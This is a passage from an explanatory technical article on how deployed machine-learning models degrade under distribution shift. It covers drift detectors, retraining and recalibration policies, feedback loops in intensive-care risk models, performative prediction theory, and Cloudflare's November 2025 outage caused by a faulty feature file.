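PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of old records in bin i and qᵢ is the share of new ones. If a feature with two equally common values moves to a 60/40 split, the PSI is 0.04. The usual threshold for a notable shift is 0.1, which in this example requires a move to about 66/34. Lee counted anything above 0.002, which a move to 52.3/47.7 is enough to exceed. The PSI registered a shift on all eight tasks by that standard, but a team using the customary threshold might have had fewer alarms.

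### What the detectors missed

All three detectors found a shift on every task, but the damage to model performance varied greatly. The last column of the table gives the most important feature's share of the model's total feature importance.

| Field to predict | Possible answers | Coverage, Feb–July 2020 | Coverage, after July 2020 | Loss in points | Share of top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
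| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 | 54% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 | 51% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 | 47% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 | 49% |
| Trade terms, per item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 | 29% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 | 24% |
| Trade terms, per order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 | 24% |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 43% |

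The detectors' readings barely tracked these losses. The rank correlation between them, which is 1 when two lists rank the tasks identically and near 0 when the rankings are unrelated, was at most 0.19. One reason is that five of the tasks (payment terms, shipping condition, sales group, sales office and trade terms per order) use the same orders and, according to Lee's breakdown, the same six features. A detector that looks only at inputs must give all five the same reading, even though their losses ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 points.

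The choice of algorithm mattered as much as the data. When Lee replaced the main algorithm, LightGBM, with CatBoost, another boosted-tree algorithm, the loss on shipping conditions fell from 71.6 points to 1.1, while the loss on shipping points rose from 18.5 to 61.8. The CatBoost figures come from a single run, but differences this large suggest that the harm depends on how a particular model uses its inputs, which cannot be learned by comparing old and new inputs.

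Coverage can also fall while accuracy rises. The model's accuracy rose by 11.9 points on shipping conditions between the two periods, and slightly on payment terms and sales groups. The scoring rule may explain this. The running total includes the answer's own probability, so if a model gives its first choice a probability of 0.97 and the cut-off is 0.93, the set is empty even if that choice is correct. Lee reports that the models for the three worst tasks became more confident after July 2020 and calls them "confidently wrong", but given the accuracy figures, some were probably both confident and correct. A business that relied on the sets would have had a serious problem, but one that used only the model's first choice might have had no reason to retrain.

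### What quarterly retraining recovered

Lee also retrained the models for the three worst tasks every quarter. Coverage rose by 18.9 points on shipping conditions and by 15.5 on payment terms, but only from 0.0% to 2.2% on sales groups. Most of the improvement came in the last two months of the test period.

This is weak evidence that retraining helps. The retraining test used one random seed, whereas the main results used 50. Judging by the published confidence interval, coverage on shipping conditions varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 27 points, which is more than the gain from retraining. The gain is also not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Its p-value, the probability of a result at least this large if retraining had no effect, was 0.036, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But with three tasks, the chance that at least one p-value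 falls below 0.05 by luck is as high as 14% if the tests are independent. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, which raises it to 0.11.

Even if the gain is real, adding it to the 50-run average of 21.8% would raise coverage to only about 41%, less than half the promised 90%.

### Dependence on a single feature

Lee attributes the uneven damage to some models depending too heavily on one feature. To measure this dependence, Lee used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction into contributions from individual features, and calculated the top feature's share of the total. Suppose a model's probability for an answer is a weighted average of the probability implied by the top feature, with weight C, and the probability implied by the other features, with weight 1 − C. If the top feature becomes misleading and implies a probability of 0 for the right answer,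 while the others still imply 0.8, the combined probability is 0.8(1 − C). That is 0.61 for C = 0.24 but only 0.37 for C = 0.54.

Across the eight tasks, the top feature's share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage. A developer can calculate the share before deployment, and Lee suggests treating anything above 40% as a warning. The sales-office model exceeded 40% but lost almost no coverage, because its top feature, the sales organisation, still took mostly familiar values after July 2020. For two of the three worst tasks, Lee identifies the top feature as the sales document number, which is different for every order.

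The warning has limits. Tasks with more possible answers also lost more coverage, and eight tasks are too few to separate the two influences. Adding eight tasks from other fields gave a correlation of 0.85 that did not depend on the number of answers. However, four of the added tasks were control datasets with no real shift, where any model was unlikely to lose much coverage. The correlation was only 0.30 for random forests, which average many independently trained trees, and 0.43 for neural networks.

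Document numbers would also have been new in the second half of 2019, but models trained on 2018 data lost no more than 2 points on the same tasks when tested on that period. Unless those earlier models relied on other features, dependence on document numbers cannot be the whole explanation. Lee's list of the six features used for the sales tasks also does not include the document number.

### Schedules in practice

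Engineers mostly retrain on a fixed schedule. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers from different companies in 2021 and 2022. Their retraining intervals ranged from an hour to several months, and nobody reported a scientific procedure for choosing one. An engineer at a financial technology company described the choice as "finger to the wind". At another company, training took three to four hours, so the team started a new run as soon as the last one finished. Another team retrained daily so it would not have to think about whether the model was out of date.

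It is reasonable to retrain on a convenient schedule when retraining takes few resources and correct answers arrive quickly, but they often arrive slowly. One engineer received feedback at least two weeks late and sometimes not at all, so a fault could go unnoticed for two weeks or more. Another company hired freelancers to label about 20 cases by hand every day. Frequent retraining is also risky, because a model retrained on faulty data carries the fault into its later predictions.

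The interviewees monitored their data, but false alarms made the alerts hard to use. A team that checks 100 features a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, should expect an average of one false alarm a day. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. Another told Shankar and colleagues that the software for alerts was easy to build, but no one knew where to set the thresholds.

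When a model failed, teams often tried other fixes before retraining. Several kept an older or simpler model ready as a fallback, and others wrote a rule to correct the output. One model for recognising names kept missing the Egyptian president's name, which has many spellings. The engineer added a text-matching rule because retraining would have meant relabelling the training data. Such rules accumulate, and one interviewee considered them too risky to remove even after the model had improved. The sample is small and the interviews predate the spread of chatbots, but three methods published in 2026 address the same difficulties of late labels, costly retraining and alerts that do not show what is wrong.

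### Estimating the loss from a few labels

A more direct approach is to monitor the model's errors instead of its inputs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small number of true labels and a helper model that predicts the rest.

Suppose a company has 1,000 recent unlabeled cases and 50 labeled ones. The helper labels all 1,050. The deployed model's error rate on the 1,000 cases is 12% by the helper's labels. On the other 50, it is 14% by the helper's labels but 20% by the true ones, so the helper's labels understate the error rate by 6 points. Adding those 6 points to the 12% gives an estimated error rate of 18%. This correction removes the helper's bias on average, however poor the helper is, as long as both groups come from the same distribution. A good helper makes the estimate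 more precise, because its mistakes vary less from case to case.

The monitor averages these estimates from the start of deployment and calculates a lower bound, L, that allows for sampling error. Before deployment it calculates an upper bound, U, on the model's normal error. It raises an alarm when

L > U + ε,

where ε is the extra error that the owner will tolerate. The bounds limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. In the main experiments that limit was 25%.

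The researchers gradually added noise to the images given to an image classifier, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. The classifier's average error passed the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760 with the helper and about step 800 with a method that used only the labelled cases. A method that used no labels never raised an alarm. In a test on a language model that answered questions, the error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with the helper and 530 with labelled cases only. The helper therefore brought the alarm forward by about 30 or 40 steps, but most of the delay remained.

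The long average also makes the monitor slow to react late in a model's life. If a model's error rate jumps to 20% after 1,000 days at 5%, the average takes another 500 days to reach 10%. An owner could restart the average from time to time, but would then have to account for the extra chances of a false alarm. The method still needs some labels that arrive promptly, and it cannot show whether retraining would help.

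### Recalibrating before retraining

When a model is no longer well calibrated but still ranks cases well, recalibration can correct its probabilities without changing its weights. For example, if 20% of borrowers given a 10% chance of default actually defaulted, recalibration changes a score of 10% to 20%. The usual method is isotonic regression, which fits a curve from old scores to observed frequencies, with the constraint that a higher score never gets a lower probability.

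Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, propose a rule that tries recalibration first because it takes less work than retraining. Once a year, the rule calculates a drift score, the average of two measures of how much the numerical and categorical features have changed. If the score is low, the rule does nothing. If it is moderate, the rule recalibrates the model, but only when calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies) has passed a set limit. If the score is high, the rule retrains the model, and also recalibrates it if either the calibration error or the AUROC has passed its limit.

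The test of the rule used 1.35 million loans, with nine yearly evaluations from 2010 to 2018. The hyperparameters stayed the same throughout, although settings chosen for old data may not suit new data. Each retraining cost 5 units and each recalibration cost 1. In the table, "yearly change" is the average change in AUROC plus the average change in calibration error from one year to the next.

| Policy | AUROC | Calibration error | Yearly change | Cost |
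|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Follow the rule | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

The rule retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice, and achieved more than half of the AUROC improvement from yearly retraining. At the stated prices, those three actions cost 7 units. The reported total of 12 makes sense if it includes the initial training, which was not counted in the cost of the no-update policy. With either total, the rule cost much less than yearly retraining.

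Its advantage in stability is doubtful, because the confidence intervals for the yearly change overlap almost completely. Rahman and Tabassum also chose the drift thresholds by comparing 23 versions of the rule on the same nine years, using data that nobody would have had in 2010. And because the rule checks the drift score first, it would miss a concept shift that left the features unchanged, however bad the predictions became. Lee's results are a reason to check the measured errors first.

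Recalibration can also restore a coverage guarantee without making the model useful again. In Lee's supply-chain tasks, a method that keeps adjusting the conformal cut-off as correct answers arrive raised coverage on sales groups by 71.8 percentage points. But the prediction sets then contained 74–89% of the 459 possible answers, or at least 340 suggestions for a single field.

### Finding the fault that matters

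If the data are faulty, it may be better to repair them and leave the model alone. A music service's records might show a drop in listening either because subscribers have lost interest or because a program failed to match some of them to their activity and filled in zeros. The numbers can look the same in both cases. Subscribers who have lost interest are more likely to cancel, so a model that predicts cancellations may need retraining or recalibration. If the matching failed, retraining would lead the model to treat zeros as normal, and a later repair would disturb it again, as the corrected sensor scale did in the furnace example.

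Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, estimate the effect of each fault by recreating it in old data whose correct answers are known. For the music service, the procedure has five steps:

1. Record how each feature was produced, including whether the match succeeded and how old the activity figures were. Compare these records between the old and the current data to find faults.
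2. Put the same faults into the old data. If current records lack 60% of ages, delete ages from the old records until they lack 60% too, and fill the gaps as the live system does.
3. Reweight the old records so that their mix of customers matches the current one, using only features that the faults have not affected.
4. Run the model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known answers. The result is an estimate of how well the model works now.
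5. Repeat the test with one fault left out. The difference between the two results estimates the benefit of repairing that fault.

The researchers simulated faults in real datasets. When values were missing from the music service's data, the procedure's estimate of the model's accuracy was off by 3.0 points on average. Reweighting on all the features, without recreating the fault, was off by 4.9, and assuming that nothing had changed was off by 13.5. But for one measure of performance on loan defaults, assuming no change gave the best estimate when values were missing.

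A simulated twelve-week deployment shows that the size of a fault is a poor guide to its importance. In week 6, matching failed for a substantial share of customers, but fixing it would have helped little. A change in how the system coded payment types looked smaller but did the most harm. In week 12, updating the stale activity figures would have lowered the model's score. Correct answers took 37 days to arrive in the simulation, so a team that waited for them would have made its first repairs more than a month late.

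The procedure assumes that engineers have recorded the right details and identified the faults, and Leest and colleagues supplied that information in most of the experiments. It also assumes that customers with the same unaffected features still behave as they used to. In week 8, the share of customers cancelling nearly doubled in a week, and the procedure missed a sharp drop in the model's performance. The procedure can estimate the harm from a broken data pipeline, but engineers still need new labels to estimate the harm from a change in behaviour that the unaffected features do not reflect.

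### Changes approved in advance

A music service can retrain its model whenever it likes, but the maker of a medical device may need a regulator's permission. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. The maker submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the maker can make the planned changes without a new application. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance, a plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has also finalised a document to help other regulators adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. These plans cover only foreseen changes, because the FDA can judge a change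 in advance only if the maker specifies what will change and which tests the new version must pass. A plan for a sepsis alarm could allow yearly retraining on recent patients with the same features and the same definition of sepsis. A plan written in 2019 could not have described a test result for a still-unknown virus as a new feature, and adding one in April 2020 would probably have required a new application.

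## Intensive-care models that change each other's data

Retraining a hospital model requires records that show how ill its patients were. If staff have been acting on the model's warnings, the records also reflect the resulting treatment, and retraining on them can make the model worse. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published the work in October 2023. The simulated models affect each other only through how staff treat patients.

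### How a successful warning changes the records

Suppose 100 patients arrive with the same warning signs, and 50 would die without extra treatment but only 10 with it. A model trained on older records predicts a 50% risk of death, so staff treat them all and 90 survive. A model retrained on these patients' records predicts a 10% risk for the next 100 patients with the same signs. If staff give extra treatment only when the predicted risk is above 30%, these patients don't get it and 50 die. Retraining on their records raises the predicted risk back to 50%, and the cycle repeats.

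Vaid and colleagues call the change in a recorded outcome a label inversion. It is formally a concept shift, but the illness is as dangerous as before. The usual remedy is to collect new labels, which in this case adds more of the distorted records.

Doctors' habits can distort records in the same way even when no model is in use. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) describes a system from 2015 that rated pneumonia patients who also had asthma as low risk. The pattern in the data was real, and the usual explanation is that hospitals gave these patients more intensive care. A hospital that had used the score to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger.

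A prediction can also bring about the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient goes without it and dies. After several years of such decisions, a retrained model puts the chance of survival for such patients at 0%. An ordinary accuracy check would not reveal the harm, because the outcomes match the predictions.

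### Three simulated deployments

The data came from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston (2008–2019) and five Mount Sinai facilities in New York (2010–2020). The models used demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results from a 12-hour window to predict death or acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can be fatal. In the main experiments, the models were boosted trees with tuned hyperparameters, and the researchers set each model's threshold to catch 90% of cases. With that share fixed, a worse model has a lower specificity, the share of patients without the outcome who correctly get no warning.

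The researchers varied the "effective intervention rate", the share of correct warnings after which staff act and prevent the outcome. If staff act on a quarter of correct warnings and treatment works for a fifth of those patients, the rate is 5%. It is also 5% if they act on a tenth and treatment works for half. The retraining results therefore depend only on the product of the two fractions.

To study retraining, the researchers divided the Boston data into ten equal periods. They trained a mortality model on one period, simulated its use in the next by changing some deaths to survivals, retrained it, and repeated this. At a rate of 5%, one retraining reduced the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. Among 1,000 patients who would survive anyway, false alarms would rise from 560 to 730. Performance levelled off after two or three retrainings, and the retrained models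 tended to underestimate risk.

In another simulation, Mount Sinai uses a kidney-injury model, then builds a mortality model from the resulting records. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 came within 72 hours of a kidney injury, so the researchers assumed that preventing the injury could prevent the death. The kidney-injury model removed 18 deaths from the records at a rate of 5% and 185 at a rate of 50%. The new mortality model lost less accuracy than the retrained one, but earlier models for sepsis, pneumonia and kidney injury could each remove deaths from the same records.

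The remaining simulation runs a kidney model and a mortality model at the same time. Staff act on the predictions in random order, and acting on one changes the patient's condition, so the simulation marks the other prediction as invalid. The rate here is how often staff act, whether or not the treatment works. "Effective accuracy" is the share of all predictions that are valid and correct.

| Simulated model | Measure | Without use | Lower rate | Higher rate |
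|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality model, retrained repeatedly | Average specificity | 0.60 | 0.48 (at 5%) | 0.41 (at 50%) |
| Mortality model, built after a kidney model | Specificity | 0.63 | 0.58 (at 5%) | 0.54 (at 50%) |
| Kidney model, used alongside a mortality model | Effective accuracy | 0.45 | 0.44 (at 10%) | 0.33 (at 75%) |
| Mortality model, used alongside a kidney model | Effective accuracy | 0.49 | 0.49 (at 10%) | 0.35 (at 75%) |

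I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the published losses as 9–39% of specificity after one retraining, 8–15% for the model built later, and 1–28% of effective accuracy for models running together. These are relative losses. The 39% loss, for example, is a fall from 0.44 to 0.27, or 17 percentage points.

### How far the numbers depend on the assumptions

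The losses grow with use, but less than proportionally. Raising the rate of use from 5% to 50% increased the loss of average specificity only from 12 points to 19. The loss at 5% is also larger than the prevented deaths can easily explain. If staff prevent a random 5% of the deaths among patients with warnings, the recorded death rate falls from 40% to 38% in one group and from 20% to 19% in another. The groups stay in the same order, so a model retrained on plenty of such data should rank patients almost as well as before.

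Part of the explanation may be that the main retraining experiments also assume that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rates as safe die because staff pay them less attention. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would die, and that the model catches 90 of them and correctly clears 396 of the other 900, a specificity of 0.44. If warnings save 5% of the 90, they save four or five people, while neglect kills about four. Those extra deaths occur among patients with low scores, so the threshold must be lowered to keep catching 90% of deaths, which causes more false alarms. Vaid and colleagues report that retraining does damage even without neglect, but the figures above include it. The simulation is better evidence for the direction of retraining's effect than for its size.

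Real clinicians don't choose at random which correct warnings to act on, and treatment doesn't work equally well for everyone. If treatment works mainly for patients with one recognisable pattern, most of the prevented deaths will be in that group. Retraining would then lower the group's predicted risk by much more than 5%, and the model could be seriously wrong about those patients even if its overall accuracy changed only slightly.

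The result for simultaneous models follows largely from the measure's definition, which counts every invalid prediction as a failure. At a rate of 75%, 5,841 of 23,053 kidney predictions (25%) and 6,962 mortality predictions (30%) became invalid, and effective accuracy fell by about the same proportions. In practice, giving fluids to protect a patient's kidneys might change the risk of death a lot or hardly at all. Vaid and colleagues recommend reissuing all of a patient's predictions after any change in treatment. The problem should therefore be smaller for a score that software recalculates every 15 minutes, like the sepsis score, than for one that staff receive once a day.

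### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. Let θ stand for a model's weights, and let D(θ) be the distribution of features and outcomes that results when people use the model with those weights. Ordinary training theory treats the distribution as fixed. Here each retraining fits the data that the previous model helped to produce:

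θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the smallest average loss on data from D(θₜ),

where the loss is the measure of error that training minimises. A model θ* is performatively stable if it has the smallest average loss on data from D(θ*), the distribution that its own use creates. Retraining a stable model returns the same model.

Repeated retraining is certain to reach a single stable point if the loss is smooth and curved like a bowl, with one clear minimum, and if a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data. Specifically, ε must be less than γ/β, where ε is the largest change in the data per unit of change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining may never settle if any of these conditions fails.

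For a single risk score with squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1. This means that raising the score by one point must change the death rate by less than one point. The 30% treatment threshold in the earlier example breaks this rule. A tiny change in a score near 30% moves the death rate by 40 points, so the score swings between 50% and 10% forever.

Suppose instead that staff respond gradually, and the chance of treatment is five-thirds of the score. A patient who scores 30% then has a 50% chance of treatment, and one who scores 50% has an 83% chance. Treatment still lowers the risk of death from 50% to 10%, so

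death rate = 0.5 − 0.4 × (5/3) × score = 0.5 − (2/3) × score.

A one-point change in the score now changes the death rate by two-thirds of a point, and retraining converges on a score of 30%. The successive scores are 50%, 17%, 39%, 24% and 34%.

At the stable point, the model predicts a 30% risk and 30% of the patients die, so it is perfectly calibrated. But only 17% died when staff used the original score of 50%. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (2022), Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues use the same risks of 50%, 10% and 30% to argue that stability can be undesirable, because patients then get milder treatment than their untreated risk justifies. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), Liley, Emerson and colleagues prove that, when higher scores lead to stronger intervention, repeated retraining can either settle on a score that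 matches the risk remaining after the intervention it prompts or alternate between two values, and they consider both outcomes bad.

Perdomo and colleagues view retraining more favourably and describe it as a natural way to reach an equilibrium. The two groups differ mostly because they want the score to predict different things. Perdomo and colleagues judge a model by its error on the outcomes that occur while it is in use, whereas Haidar-Wehbe and Liley want a doctor to know the risk under usual care, before anyone has acted on a score. The levelling-off that Vaid and colleagues observed looks like an approach to a stable point, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one for boosted trees, because their training lacks the required bowl shape.

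### Evidence from hospitals

In 2018, *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* described feedback loops from deployed models as "not yet observed in healthcare", although researchers had noted them in predictive policing. Much of the later evidence comes from simulations. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) took a published hospital model and added simulated treatments to its patients' records. Unlike Vaid and colleagues, they varied the intervention rate and the treatment's effectiveness separately. The measured AUROC fell substantially as both approached 100%, even though the model stayed the same.

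This supports the first half of the loop, in which successful treatment changes the labels, but does not test retraining. The loop could start if a hospital saw the apparent decline, concluded that a useful model had become outdated, and retrained it on the altered records.

A pilot of a model that predicts death after surgery comes closer to field evidence. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports that the model's AUROC fell modestly after deployment and that clinicians intervened because of its output. But staff used the tool in only some cases, and the fall could easily have come from a difference in patients, since the original training data included outpatients while the new test covered inpatients.

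The sepsis alarm could plausibly show this effect. Hospitals that trained version 2 on their own patients after years of version 1 alerts may have used records that reflect treatment prompted by those alerts. The 2026 validation did not isolate this influence, which would be hard to detect because hospital records normally show that a patient received antibiotics but not whether the doctor would have ordered them without the alert.

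### Recording which warnings staff act on

Vaid and colleagues therefore want hospitals to record which predictions staff act on. Developers could then add a feature that marks patients whose care a prediction changed, or leave those patients out of the training data. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid also asks government agencies to issue guidelines.

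Neither method fully repaired the simulated models. Models tended to rely too heavily on the added feature and then did worse on later patients. Ansari and colleagues also warn that a model may learn to associate the intervention itself with danger, because staff treat people who are already at high risk. Leaving out treated patients removes many of the high-risk cases that are most important for training. The patients who remain are also a biased sample, because doctors may have left them untreated for good reasons missing from the records.

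*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, cites work in which models retrained on a hospital's full history were less affected by feedback loops than models updated only on recent data. The older records include patients whose care no model had influenced, but they become less useful when diseases or treatments change.

Ansari and colleagues propose correcting a model's measured performance by estimating what would have happened without it. Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 patients, 40 of whom would suffer the predicted harm under usual care. Staff act on the alerts and prevent 20 of these cases, so only 20% of the alerts look correct. If the hospital knows how many cases were prevented, it can add them back and recover the true figure of 40%. The correction worked well in simulations, but it requires a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect. If doctors choose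 whom to treat for reasons missing from the records, that estimate may be wrong, and the hospital cannot tell from the data whether it is.

### Withholding some scores

A more direct way to learn the risk under usual care is to leave some patients without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose that a hospital pick these patients at random, treat them according to ordinary medical judgement, and retrain the model only on their records. A larger group makes the model more accurate but leaves more people without its help. Under the researchers' assumptions, a well-chosen group size keeps the total cost from growing faster than N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. A population eight times as large would then have about four times the total cost, or half the cost per patient.

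In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) think a case can be made for withholding some SPARRA scores, which estimate a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in Scotland over the next year. Family doctors see the score as one piece of information among many, and any harm from withholding it is likely to be small and slow. But Chislett and colleagues call withholding the Epic Sepsis Model's scores a "gross violation" of research ethics, with or without consent, because a missed warning could kill a patient within hours.

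Asking for consent doesn't solve the problem, because volunteers may differ from other patients, which would bias the retrained model, and seriously ill hospital patients are poorly placed to agree freely. Withholding scores from randomly chosen hospitals would give everyone in the same hospital equal care, but whether patients benefit would then depend on where they live. The dilemma is most serious for the most important models, since a missing or wrong score can be fatal. Chislett and colleagues point out that retraining on altered records or never updating the model also exposes patients to harm.

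Their argument against withholding sepsis scores assumes that the scores help, which was uncertain for version 1. A hospital can more easily justify a randomised trial before anyone has shown that a model benefits patients. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that assign the model to some units or hospitals and not others. The comparison group would supply records unaffected by the model for the first retraining. Another such group becomes harder to justify once staff rely on the model.

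*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk* (2025) avoids random withholding by comparing patients just below the alert threshold with those just above it. The two groups are almost equally ill, but only patients above the threshold trigger the intervention, so a difference in outcomes indicates how much the intervention helps. The method allows for updates to the model and the threshold, and in simulations it gave stable results with 3,000 patients. It is less informative about the patients with the highest scores, whose records treatment may change most, because there is no similar untreated group to compare them with.

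## Data sources that change without warning: Cloudflare and a hospital record system

In the simulated intensive-care units, the records changed because staff acted on a model's warnings. Inputs can also change while the people they describe stay the same, if somebody alters the database that supplies them. In November 2025 such a change crashed much of Cloudflare's network, and an automated test detected it within minutes. In 2008 a Boston hospital replaced its intensive-care record system, and a later study found that models trained on the old records would have kept producing scores while losing much of their accuracy. Both are examples of what Sculley and colleagues call unstable data dependencies.

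### How a database change stopped web traffic

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Its Bot Management service uses a machine-learning model to give each request a bot score, which indicates whether a person or a program sent it. Website owners can write rules based on the score, such as blocking every request that looks automated. The model depends on a feature file, which lists the features it uses. Attackers change their methods quickly, so a program rebuilds the file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in the network.

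*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), which the company's chief executive published the same day, traces the failure to the query that built this file. The query requested the name and type of every column in a table. Users reached the table through a database called "default", but its data were stored in a second database called "r0". The query did not specify which database to use, which had been harmless because users could see descriptions only of the tables in "default". At 11:05 (all times are UTC), engineers began giving users explicit access to "r0" as well, to control permissions more precisely. The query then started to return duplicate rows.

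The file normally listed about 60 features. The software that routes traffic accepted at most 200, because it reserves memory for them in advance to save time, and the new file exceeded that limit. Prince writes that the file doubled in size, but twice 60 is only 120. To pass 200, it must have contained more than three rows per feature on average, and Prince does not explain the difference in the post.

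The code that loaded the file detected that it was too long. But the programmers had used an instruction, called "unwrap" in the Rust language, that stops the program if the previous step returns an error. The routing software therefore crashed, and visitors saw an error page instead of the website.

### Why staff suspected an attack

Engineers were applying the permission change to the database cluster gradually. The query produced a bad file whenever it ran on a part of the cluster with the new permissions, and a good one otherwise. The network therefore failed, recovered when a good file arrived, and failed again, which internal faults rarely cause. Once the change had reached the whole cluster, every file was bad and the failure became constant.

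Gradual deployment normally limits the damage from a mistake, but here it gave little protection because one bad part of the cluster could send a file to every machine. It also made the fault harder to diagnose. By coincidence, Cloudflare's public status page went down too, although it runs outside the company's network. Some staff thought an attacker was targeting both, and feared another in the recent series of very large denial-of-service attacks they had dealt with, which flood a network with requests.

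| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the permission change |
| 11:20 or 11:28 | Errors begin (the post gives both times) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Two affected services switch to an older version of the routing software |
| 13:37 | Staff are confident that the feature file is the trigger and work on restoring an old one |
| 14:24 | Staff stop the production of new files |
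| 14:30 | A good file reaches the network and most traffic flows again |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

Detection took a few minutes, but staff needed more than two hours to be confident about the cause. In the Hacker News thread *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025 post mortem* (2025), Prince gave three reasons for the slow recovery. The team first suspected an attack, then had no ready way to insert a good file into the distribution queue, and finally had to restart programs on many machines to clear the bad files. Cloudflare's security checks also kept some staff from the tools they needed. Many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that had failed.

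### Visitors blocked without an error

Some customers were still on an older version of the routing software, which did not crash but failed to calculate bot scores and gave all traffic a score of zero. Low scores indicate bots, so a shop with a rule to block requests scoring below 30, for example, would have blocked every visitor, including human customers. Prince says that customers with rules to block bots would have seen many false positives, while those whose rules did not use the score noticed nothing.

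Cloudflare's email filter also kept running but got worse. It temporarily lost access to a source of data on the reputation of senders' IP addresses, so it detected spam less accurately. The company observed no critical effect on customers. A monitor that counted only error pages would have missed both problems. Checking the scores themselves would easily have caught the first, since it is very unlikely that every request to every site comes from a bot.

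### What Cloudflare changed afterwards

On the day of the outage, Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, to add switches for turning off individual features everywhere, to stop error reports from overloading its machines, and to review how each part of the routing software handles errors. Commenters on Hacker News pointed out that the list did not include releasing configuration files gradually. They compared the outage with one at the security company CrowdStrike the year before, in which a bad data file also crashed the software that read it. Others answered that a system for blocking attackers has to update quickly.

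On 5 December 2025 a change to a security tool caused a second outage, which affected 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published two weeks later, made gradual release of configuration the company's top priority. Cloudflare already released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to a growing share of customers. Configuration changes had skipped these stages and reached most of the network within seconds, a speed the company now concluded was "rarely necessary". It also identified two places where better error handling could have contained the November failure. The bot module could have fallen back on safe defaults, and the routing software could have let traffic through when the bot module failed.

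The repair work led to another outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new program meant to delete blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to announce. Its query left a filter empty, so the server returned all the blocks instead of only those awaiting deletion. The program withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in the 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it, and full recovery took just over five hours from the start of the outage. No machine-learning model was involved, but the error resembles the one in November because in both cases a query returned far more rows than its programmer expected, and a program then acted on all of them. Cloudflare's planned remedies include an automatic stop for unusually fast or broad changes.

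Cloudflare reported in May 2026 that it had completed the plan. A new system called Snapstone releases configuration changes step by step, monitors their effects and reverses any that cause problems. If a machine cannot read a new feature file, it keeps using the old one, or lets traffic through if it has none. A company rule now requires every service to check that its upstream inputs are in the expected state, and AI code reviewers flag code that breaks it.

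The company says a file like November's would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. This is plausible, because a crash is the easiest kind of fault to notice in a staged release. A file that gave every visitor a score of zero without causing a crash would be harder to catch. The release would stop only if the monitoring included the scores or the number of blocked visitors.

### A hospital's measurements get new codes

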